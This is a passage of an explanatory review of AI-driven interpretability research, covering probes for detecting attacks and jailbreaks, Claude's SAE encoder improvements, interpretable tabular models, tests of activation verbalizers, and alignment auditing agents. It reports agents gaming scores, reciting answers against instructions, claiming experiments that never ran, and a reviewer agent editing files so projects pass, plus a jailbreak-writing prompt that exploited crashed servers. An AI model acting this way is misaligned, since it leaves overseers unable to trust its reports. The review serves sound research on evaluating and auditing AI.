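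The best human designs also use maxima. One takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares the designs on test prompts. The overall error is a weighted average over nine kinds of prompt, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary prompts.

| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed jailbreaks | False alarms on long prompts | Overall error |
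|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (AlphaEvolve's starting point) | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 7.8% | 42.3% | 1.1% | 2.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 4.8% | 11.3% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Human design, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
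| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a detection prompt | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

AlphaEvolve's final design was about as good as the human one. When Kramár and colleagues used resampling to estimate the effect of repeating the training, the human design won 51% of the time. AlphaEvolve had some extra help because its search scored designs on long prompts, which the main comparison kept for the final test. On public classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, where length wasn't a problem, its final design only matched the attention probe it started from.

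AlphaEvolve's target didn't include jailbreaks, which here are attack prompts rewritten to get past safeguards. As the jailbreak column shows, the early design missed 42% of them, compared with 2.4% for the probe it was supposed to improve. The later design made up much of this difference, but not all of it.

This is Gemini helping to interpret Gemini only in a loose sense. The models in AlphaEvolve received only programs and scores, not activations, so sharing weights with the target would have given them no obvious advantage.

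### How a search can climb noise

The error that AlphaEvolve was minimising fell steeply at the start of the run. Kramár and colleagues believe much of this drop came from "climbing randomness". A probe's training starts from random numbers, and some starts give better results by chance, so a search that keeps whatever scores best will keep lucky probes as well as good designs.

The effect grows with the number of attempts. Suppose 2,500 designs are equally good, each with a true error of 10%, and luck shifts the measured error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best measured error will be about 3.5 standard deviations below the average, at 6.5%. The search seems to have removed a third of the error, but the chosen design is no better than the others. Averaging nine random starts for each design takes nine times as much compute, but it cuts the standard deviation to a third,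 so the best design seems to have an error of 8.8%, which is closer to the true 10%.

The team trained several starts per design inside the search. For the main comparison, they trained every design from 100 random starts, picked the best start on validation data and measured it on separate test data. Picking a start this way lowered the error by 0.8 points on average, with a median of 0.3. The whole gain from the attention probe to AlphaEvolve's final design was 1.0 point. That gain is probably real, because both designs got 100 starts and AlphaEvolve's had the lower error in more than 96% of the resampled comparisons. The gain looked larger on the search curve, where AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one, than in the main comparison, which weights the errors differently and where it closed 28%.

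A search can exploit a loophole in its score, and more random starts don't prevent this. Kramár and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve improve a prompt for writing jailbreaks. In early runs, it sometimes wrote jailbreaks so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing responses as successes. After the team changed this rule, the improved prompt eventually raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. The team found such surprises common, so much of the human work moved from designing probes to designing the evaluation. They recommend starting with short runs, tracking measures that the search isn't optimising, and fixing the evaluation before a longer run.

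### Claude's improvements to sparse autoencoders

SAEs are harder to score because nobody knows a real model's true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations. They created 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space and added together a random combination of about 34 to make each activation. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have room for only 4,096 features because a real model probably also has more features than any SAE trained on it can hold.

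Two scores compare an SAE with the truth. F1 measures whether its features activate at the right times:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of an SAE feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences that the SAE feature detects. A feature that detects 80 of 100 occurrences and never activates elsewhere has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.89. The other score, feature match, is the average cosine similarity between each SAE direction and the true direction it is paired with. The best human-designed SAE scored 0.88 on F1 and 0.78 on feature match. Probes trained with the correct answers reached an F1 of 0.97.

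In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) gave the benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6 and left it running in a loop. In each round, Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes on one GPU and wrote a report. By morning, F1 had risen to 0.95. After another day with occasional suggestions from Chanin, F1 reached 0.97, matching the probes, and the feature match reached 0.84. Chanin estimates that the feature match can't go much above 0.87 with only 4,096 features, so Claude achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain.

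Some of the ideas Claude used came from Chanin. Claude started training with more active features per token and gradually reduced the number, which was already an option in Chanin's code. The best human design was a Matryoshka SAE, in which nested groups of features, such as the first 128 and the first 512, must each rebuild the activation on their own. Claude limited how much these groups influenced one another during training, an idea in both Chanin's code and instructions. But Claude found two other techniques in published papers unprompted. One gives slightly more weight to activations that the SAE rebuilds badly, and it helped a little. The other, a new encoder, impressed Chanin most.

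An ordinary SAE encoder calculates all its feature values in one pass. Sparse coding, an older approach, searches for the best values separately for each activation. It makes the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity as SAE training. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) describes the traditional algorithm for this, ISTA, which repeatedly corrects its own answer. In the notation used for SAEs, one correction is

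z_f ← shrink(z_f + η d_f · (h − ĥ))

The algorithm reconstructs the activation, computes how much of the reconstruction error lies along each feature's direction, adjusts that feature's value by a fraction η of that amount, and sets small values to zero. A 2010 technique called LISTA trains a network to approximate the algorithm's final answer in a few steps.

Suppose the direction for "dog" is (1, 0, 0), for "wolf" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and for "snow" (0, 0, 1). An activation with 5 of "dog" and 2.5 of "snow" is (5, 0, 2.5). If the encoder takes the dot product with each direction, it gets 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 2.5 for "snow". "Wolf" scores highly only because its direction overlaps with that of "dog", but an SAE that keeps the two strongest features would pick "dog" and "wolf".

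Rebuilding the activation from all three values gives (6.8, 2.4, 2.5), which overshoots by (1.8, 2.4, 0). The overshoot has a dot product of 1.8 with "dog", 3 with "wolf" and 0 with "snow". Subtracting 0.3 times each dot product from the matching value leaves 4.46 for "dog", 2.1 for "wolf" and 2.5 for "snow". The SAE now correctly keeps "dog" and "snow".

Claude's encoder makes one such correction, with η = 0.3, and reuses the ordinary encoder's weights. Making more than three corrections, or using separate weights for each, improved the SAE's reconstruction of activations but made it match the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already seen this with another kind of SAE, which picks its features one at a time. It reconstructed activations better than any other SAE they tested but scored poorly on the true features. It seems to exploit accidental overlaps between directions,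 since a wrong mixture of "wolf" and other features can still add up to nearly the right activation.

Bussmann, another researcher, ran a group of Claude agents on the same benchmark and got a different improvement. After the ordinary encoding, it asks of each active feature how much of the activation would be missing in that feature's direction if the feature were removed:

score = d_f · (h − ĥ) + z_f |d_f|²

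It switches off features with low scores. In the example, "dog" scores −1.8 + 5 = 3.2, "snow" scores 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, and "wolf" scores −3 + 3 = 0, so "wolf" is switched off. This removed about a third of the active features and raised F1 to 0.989, higher than the probes' F1. Checking the encoder's first answer helped in both runs, which makes it less likely that either gain was a fluke of one search.

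Claude was a less reliable judge of its own experiments. In one round, a bug kept its code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Errors like this are easy to miss because people have little reason to go back to an idea that supposedly failed, whereas a false success will probably fail when someone tries to build on it. Claude also kept building on whatever had worked first, and Chanin had to push it towards different ideas.

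### Testing the improvements on real models

Claude had optimised its SAE on a single artificial model, and Chanin suspects that some of the gain is specific to that model. Checking this requires testing the SAE on other data. More random starts wouldn't help, because the benchmark's scores hardly vary from run to run.

So far the results are disappointing. In Chanin's tests on real language models, the new encoder seemed to break at η = 0.3, and at smaller values any effect was too small to separate from noise. Chanin used SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, but its measures often gave conflicting results about whether a change had helped. A proper test of one change could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

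Two months later, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that some of SAEBench's measures were unreliable. Two of them, which test whether switching off certain features removes one concept and leaves others alone, could get worse the longer an SAE trained. In one setting of these tests, the average score was 0.094, but two SAEs had to differ by 0.083 to be told apart from a single run of each. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the designs, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several others, each random start produced a different winner. An AI system that optimized such a measure would mostly select runs that scored well by chance.

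The most reliable measure used probes on 113 datasets instead of the usual five. It could distinguish very different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but could not reliably distinguish similar ones.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews similar corrections that other researchers have tried on real models. It reports that extra ISTA steps improved reconstruction but hardly changed the results of probes trained on the features. In Gemma-2-2B, SAEs that pick features one at a time did worse than ordinary SAEs on such probes and took much longer to train. None of these methods is exactly Claude's encoder, but the results make it less likely that its gains will carry over fully to real models.

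AI agents can also optimise SAEs on real activations. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, included this among five research tasks for their system, using Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The agents had to improve reconstruction with a fixed number of active features, without changing the model's behaviour or leaving features unused. This avoids having to transfer results from artificial data, but the goal doesn't require the features to be meaningful. An SAE in the review above had no unused features on Gemma and still did worse than a standard SAE on the probe tests.

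### Methods for machine readers

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had agents optimise interpretability, with a language model as the reader. The agents designed models for tables of data, such as one that predicts house prices from size and location, rather than studying neural activations. Each model had to predict well and print a text description of itself.

To score the description, GPT-4o reads it and answers questions about the model. If a model prints y = 2.98 x₀ + 1.97 x₁ + 0.03 x₂ + 0.01, GPT-4o might have to calculate the prediction when x₀ = 2 and the other inputs are 0 (5.97), identify the input that matters least, or find the value of x₀ that would produce a certain prediction. The interpretability score is the share of questions it gets right. OpenAI scored neuron labels with a similar test, in which GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activity from its label.

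Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, produced 467 models over nine runs. The best were both accurate and readable, though models usually trade one for the other. One of them, HingeEBM, predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, the most accurate existing model in the comparison. GPT-4o correctly answered 71% of questions about HingeEBM and 17% of questions about TabPFN.

Some agents also cheated by writing the answers into the descriptions, which Singh and colleagues had told them not to do. This happened most often in a Codex run with extra-high reasoning effort. The team caught it because they had withheld 157 of their 200 questions from the agents. Models that recited answers did well on the 43 questions the agents could see and much worse on the others.

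A subtler problem is that a model's printed description can misstate its predictions, and the extra questions may not catch this. In eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agent had designed the description separately from the part that makes predictions. For example, HingeEBM prints a single slope for an input even when its predictions follow a bent line. Suppose a model predicts 0 whenever x is negative and 2x otherwise, but prints a slope of 1. A reader would expect −3 at x = −3, where the model predicts 0. Some questions would expose this, but for others the correct answer comes from the formula that generated the data, not from the model, so a description could fit the data and still misdescribe the model.

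"Interpretable" here means that a particular reader can answer a given set of questions. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the stricter GPT-5.4 as the reader, the scores of TabPFN and another existing model fell to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description didn't contain the information, whereas GPT-4o had guessed and was sometimes right. The two readers still mostly agreed on which models were easier to read, with a correlation of 0.83, so the agents hadn't just found a style that only GPT-4o could read.

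The descriptions were also useful in practice. Singh and colleagues gave ten of the models to four AI data analysts and had GPT-4o score their work against analyses by human experts. Scores rose by 8% for the strongest analyst and by 73% for the weakest. Recommending existing packages in the same words changed the scores by less than 4%.

Nobody has tested whether people find these models easier to understand. People may well find them easier, because many of the descriptions are short equations, but a format that only machines could follow would score just as well. This matters for a safety audit, because people who can't read a description have to trust another AI system's account of it.

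### Old techniques in new combinations

Almost every part of these methods already existed. Taking a maximum over tokens is an old technique in text classification, and LISTA was published 16 years before Claude used it. The combination wasn't entirely new either. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had studied what SAEs lose by encoding in one pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), which appeared in the same month as Chanin's experiment, compared LISTA with other step-by-step encoders.

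This is a weak objection to calling the methods new, because human researchers work the same way. Kramár and colleagues built their own best probe by combining attention with a rolling window from earlier work. Claude's search was useful because it explored ideas that Chanin hadn't. Chanin works on SAEs but had never heard of LISTA, and thinks an expert in classical sparse coding would have found the idea obvious. A model that knows both fields can try such combinations with little effort.

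A combination's performance outside the test that produced it matters more than its novelty. AlphaEvolve's use of a maximum does reasonably well by this standard, since it fixes a problem that is easy to explain and the researchers had reached the same solution separately. The most original part of Claude's encoder, the single correction with η = 0.3, was the part that seemed to fail on real models.

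In all three projects, people decided what to measure. Kramár and colleagues changed the rule that rewarded crashed servers, Chanin checked whether SAEBench could be trusted, and Singh and colleagues withheld the questions that exposed cheating. An AI system could also propose a new score, but someone would still need a way to tell whether it was good.

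## The sceptical view that fluent descriptions may not report the activation

Sceptics accept that explainers and agents often give correct answers, but they question where those answers come from. A model that describes an activation correctly may have read it, but it could also have got the answer in three other ways:

- It recovered the input text, and the answer follows from the text. To test for this, researchers put the same question to a model that has the text but no activation. If that model does equally well, the correct answers are no evidence of anything beyond the text.
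- It knew the answer already. Here the test is to teach the target something the explainer doesn't know, or the reverse, and see whose knowledge the description follows.
- It remembered a published finding about the target. Researchers can ask for the finding before the model has run any experiments, or scramble the experimental results and see whether the answer changes.

An answer drawn from the text, the explainer's prior knowledge or published work can still be correct. The source matters because auditors need help with cases where none of these contains the answer.

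### Answers that are already in the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* applied the first test to LatentQA and Patchscopes, using a benchmark from earlier papers on these methods. For example, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the explainer has to name the country's currency. The explainer was the target model for Patchscopes and a fine-tuned copy of it for LatentQA. For the baseline, the researchers gave the same model the text and the question, but no activations. The scores are averages over six kinds of fact.

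| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The researchers then trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. When ordinary Llama answered the questions from the reconstructed text, it averaged 64%, compared with 61% for LatentQA at the same layer. An explainer could therefore pass this benchmark by recovering the text and working out the answer itself.

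That doesn't prove that LatentQA works this way. Even if it does, it is still reading activations, because it never received the text and had no other way to learn which country was mentioned. But the benchmark can't show that it read any information the target model had added beyond what was in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede a similar limitation in their five tests of whether NLA explanations recover known facts. A language model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so they use the tests only to compare one NLA with another.

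The secret-word tests are the best reply to the sceptics, because the text doesn't contain the answer. Activation oracles and NLAs both named the hidden word often enough to show that some explainers can report information that isn't in the text, though not reliably.

### Labels for untrained networks

A good label on an SAE feature can also come from the text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies had learned nothing, so features found in them can't be learned concepts.

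A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 features from each SAE and then took a test called fuzzing, in which it used the label to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activate the feature. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. For SAEs trained on the largest model, the scores for its trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word received a fresh random embedding.

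The control suggests an explanation. A random network still starts from the same embedding each time the word "bread" appears, so an SAE can find a "bread" direction, and the label "the word bread" will be correct. But the feature comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned about bread.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens:

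H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that activates on only one token has H = 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has H = 3. In trained models, H rose in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

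SAEs may still find something in trained models, and their labels may still be correct. The label scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models than in larger ones. But a high average score is evidence that a method has found what a model learned only if the researchers also report the score for a randomised copy. The risk of being misled is greater when an AI system designs the method, because a search for high label scores could succeed by finding features for single words.

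### The explainer's own knowledge

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* used invented people to test whether explainers rely on prior knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the target model on biographies and interviews that gave each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. They made three versions of the data. In the first, the facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, both the names and the facts were made up.

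With the stereotyped facts, LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model given only the name and the question. With the shuffled facts, LatentQA's score fell to 3%, and with the made-up facts both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions. In the shuffled version, the explainers' answers matched the stereotypes better than what the target had learned. They seem to have recovered the name from the activations and inferred the other facts from it.

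The researchers also taught the made-up facts to the explainer. Averaged over the six questions, LatentQA then scored 24% when the target knew the facts and 27% when it didn't. Patchscopes scored 35% and 37%. Some correct answers were luck, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets one attempt for each layer of the explainer. But if the explainers' answers had come from the target's knowledge, the scores should have been lower when the target had none.

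This experiment is weaker evidence for the sceptical view than it looks, because the facts may have been hard for any method to read. A linear probe trained to read them from the activations averaged only 25%. Activation oracles have since done better on a similar test.

Self-interpretation makes this problem harder to detect. If the explainer is an exact copy of the target, both have the same knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them supplied it. The simplest solution is to fine-tune the target after making the copy, as in the secret-word tests. The 2025 paper suggests another solution, choosing questions that the two models answer differently and checking whether the explainer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

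### Findings the agent already knows

Agents that run experiments can take another shortcut. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits from six published studies. For each attention head or MLP in a circuit, the agent reviewed earlier results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could patch activations, see which tokens a head attends to, and convert a layer's activation directly into next-token probabilities. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched those of the human researchers.

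The agent's descriptions matched the human ones fairly well, but so did those of a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote each description in a single step. If designing experiments made no difference to the score, the score probably didn't measure how well the agent experimented.

Some of the answers may have come from memory. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about this circuit, it listed the roles of the heads along with their layers and numbers. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing it. During the analysis, Claude didn't mention recognising the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, so a reader couldn't have told from the agent's report that it might already know the circuit. For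 another circuit, Claude showed no sign of remembering the study but could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the team mixed the real results with scrambled ones:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Suppose the real results give "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "store" 0.02, and scrambling swaps them. At α = 0.7, the agent sees about 0.25 for "Mary" and 0.57 for "store", yet scores hardly fell until α was above 0.7. Memory could explain this, but so could careful reading, because if each result is scrambled differently, "Mary" will stand out across many results. Above 0.7 the scores fell sharply, so the agent wasn't just relying on memory.

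Agreement with human researchers is also a poor standard if those researchers were wrong. One study had called an attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Their proposed alternative doesn't need human descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model. The researchers swap the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what it writes to the residual stream (OV):

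distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's next-token probabilities, and is 0 if nothing changes. Each head then gets a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, s is 0.5. A negative score means the head is more like those in another group.

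Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five circuits tested, averaged over heads. The human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree better with the human ones.

The test checks whether heads belong together, not whether the description of what they do is right, so a good grouping with a wrong description would still pass. It also can't detect memorisation, though an answer's source matters less if the answer holds up when someone checks it against the model. Using unpublished circuits is safer for measuring an agent's skill. Khan and colleagues did something close to this with their small transformers.

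### Experiments that never ran

An agent can also misreport what it did. In the 2025 conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that remove part of a model and measure the effect) when their code contained no such step. Others presented a check that involved no intervention as proof of cause and effect. One agent claimed to have validated a circuit when it had only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had been given. Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing them.

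Tan's group built a reviewer, MechEvalAgent, on Claude Code. It reads a project's report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used it on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half replicating known work and half answering open questions, and people had written the other ten.

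More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on whether the work could be reproduced, and 80% failed at least one on whether the plan, code and conclusions were consistent with each other. These figures may overstate the problems, because one failure in any of three review runs counted, and some failures were minor, such as an invalid file. The human projects also had problems, including missing code for published experiments.

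Some failures were serious. An agent replicating the "Mary and John" circuit concluded that its results strongly supported the published account, although the circuit it tested achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance. The researchers suspect that the agent remembered the expected conclusion. In another project, removing the circuit that an agent had called important had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

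MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of its judgements, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. It found 67 of the 87 problems the humans found, and 51 they missed. However, the human reviewers were among the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project.

The reviewer has some of the same faults as the agents. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues added file restrictions and a second agent to check its replications, but Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such a reviewer properly. For now, MechEvalAgent is most useful when it points to a particular line of code, because a person can check that.

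### False claims in NLA explanations

An NLA explanation contains many claims, and some of those about the input text are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims and judge them. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA correctly described records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a historical source that wasn't in the passage.

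According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA's claims about themes were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two other signs that help separate true claims from false ones. True claims were more likely to appear in the explanations of several nearby tokens. This helps an auditor choose which claims to follow up, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer could repeat a mistake when the activations come from nearly the same context. Deleting a true claim from an explanation also worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to be a good test of any single claim.

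The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training in the Claude NLAs, though it should have gradually fallen if true claims help reconstruction more. The problem got worse in smaller open models. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three models and found that an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In Zhang and Turner's normally trained NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. These results may differ from Anthropic's because of the size of the models or how each team judged the claims.

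Dingeto suggests that the false details may appear because the activation often doesn't contain the true ones. A verbalizer trained to write specific text then has to fill in details that it can't read from the activation. In tests on Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The change made a clear difference for only about 2% of claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But probes trained on the activations were also only about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject.

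The explanations are still useful. Lek and colleagues judged 76% to 93% of claims in Anthropic's four released NLAs to be unsupported or contradicted, yet a reader model given only an explanation could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. For example, one source text gave the real name of a singer whose stage name was Jonn Hart. The explanation gave three different names as the real one, all wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text was about someone's real name.

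The count of unsupported claims may also overstate how often NLAs are wrong. The judge sees only the text up to the activation and marks anything that doesn't follow from it as unsupported. If an NLA correctly reported that a model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit", the judge would mark that claim as unsupported. Auditors are most interested in claims like this, and error rates for claims about the text are weak evidence of how accurate they are. Sceptics can fairly reply that a tool that gets most checkable details wrong hasn't earned trust on the rest. It is sensible to treat such claims as leads, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. Bazzani and Mossing have developed extensions that reduce the number of false claims, and others that let NLAs use activations from several layers and tokens.

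### What the warm-start prompt may build in

Before reinforcement learning, the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's instructions for these summaries are to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, rather than to describe the text, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. The instructions include suggested kinds of features, such as genre, grammar and logical structure, and the last feature should describe the end of the text.

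One model is imagining another's processing without seeing its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and "inevitably introduces unknown biases". They wanted the verbalizer to start close to the kind of answer it would eventually have to give. To limit the biases, they mostly used ordinary documents instead of conversations, where Claude might have guessed at an assistant's motives, but they didn't study the effect carefully.

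The prompt could affect explanations in at least two ways. First, the verbalizer learns to present whatever it finds as an expectation or a thought. For example, it may write that a model "expects" a closing bracket when the activation shows only that a bracket is open. Second, Claude's summaries contain what a good reader would infer from the text, so the warm start trains the verbalizer to make such inferences, which the text-only test is meant to catch.

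Reinforcement learning can correct some of this. Besides adding the fixed sentence about Carthage, Zhang and Turner had Claude work a love of Carthage into all its summaries. Only 9% of the explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and 0.6% after 200. But a bias related to the activation would be harder to remove, as their experiment with false summaries showed. Calling a mismatch "deception" instead of "inconsistency" takes no extra space, and a reconstructor trained with the verbalizer may work equally well with either word.

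Šekrst and Geld compare fluent descriptions of activations with people's accounts of why they did something, which research shows often don't match the process that led them to do it. They argue that rebuilding an activation from text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes what the activation does.

The warm start can't account for everything in the explanations, though. It didn't teach the verbalizer which users an early version of Opus 4.6 took for Russian speakers, and the training data later supported that explanation. The warm-start prompt has more influence on the interpretation in an explanation. Researchers could measure this influence by writing several warm-start prompts, training an NLA from each, and keeping only the conclusions that appear in all of them.

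### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test needs a target model with a property that the explainer doesn't already know about and can't infer from the text. It also needs cases where the property is absent, because otherwise an explainer that always reports a hidden motive would pass. Researchers should ask the same question of a reader who has only the text, and of the explainer when it is given activations from a model that lacks the property. If the explainer gives the same answer for both models, it isn't detecting the difference between them.

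A description of why a model did something should also help predict what the model will do in a slightly different situation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called CHIVE. An agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and samples new responses to see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misread it in only 1 of 30.

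Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether each edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. It received the original conversation and the proposed edit, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by 15 or less. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions for either of the two target models. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings.

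This is the strongest evidence against the tools on natural behaviour, but it doesn't show that their descriptions were false. The tools usually mentioned both the thing that the edit changed and the behaviour, but left out the connection between them. When an edit did matter, the NLA's output explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. The tools sometimes gave Claude useful information, but their output was misleading or beside the point often enough to cancel out the benefit. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same kinds of tools help in tests where researchers have trained a model to hide something. The conversation alone may be a good enough guide to ordinary behaviour but a much worse one when a model is hiding something.

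Changing the activation and watching the behaviour is a more direct test, but it can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a direction made of two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching this direction changed the model's answer through a route the model hadn't been using. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a successful intervention as only moderate evidence about how a model works, and ask for tests that rule out other routes. Steering with an edited NLA explanation has the same weakness.

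Dingeto proposes training the target model to keep chosen information in a form that a linear probe can read, so that auditors can check some of an explanation's claims against an independent probe. In Pythia-160M, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, up from 82% without this training, and the model predicted text almost as well. However, someone has to choose the information in advance, so the method can't check an explanation that reports something nobody expected.

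The secret-word experiments come closest of the tests so far to meeting these conditions. An oracle's score of 21% on them is therefore better evidence that it can read a model's activations than LatentQA's 64% on currencies and similar facts.

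## What AI-found features add beyond human-led methods

AI systems could improve on human-led interpretability research by covering more ground than people have time for, reaching the same results sooner, finding things nobody had thought to look for, or finding concepts that people have no word for. Greater scale and speed would make existing research more efficient. Unexpected findings and unfamiliar concepts could be more valuable, but they are harder to credit to an AI system, because that requires comparing its findings with what people or simpler tools would have found anyway.

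### Scale and speed

Scale is the easiest gain to demonstrate. GPT-4 labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which people would be unlikely to do by hand, although its labels were worse than theirs. Speed can also reduce quality. Researchers took about a day to find four neurons, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent found two of them in under two minutes but missed the other two. In SAEScientist-Bench, the best agent's features steered a model a little over half as well as the experts' features.

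Alignment audits, in which investigators look for hidden aims and unwanted behaviour in a model, usually before its release, allow a more direct comparison. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an audit that Anthropic ran as a game. Four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing that it had a hidden aim, and three teams found the aim, using SAEs among other techniques. Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post, the agent won 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

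If ten independent agents each have a 13% chance of succeeding, at least one will succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But someone still has to recognise which of the ten reports is right.

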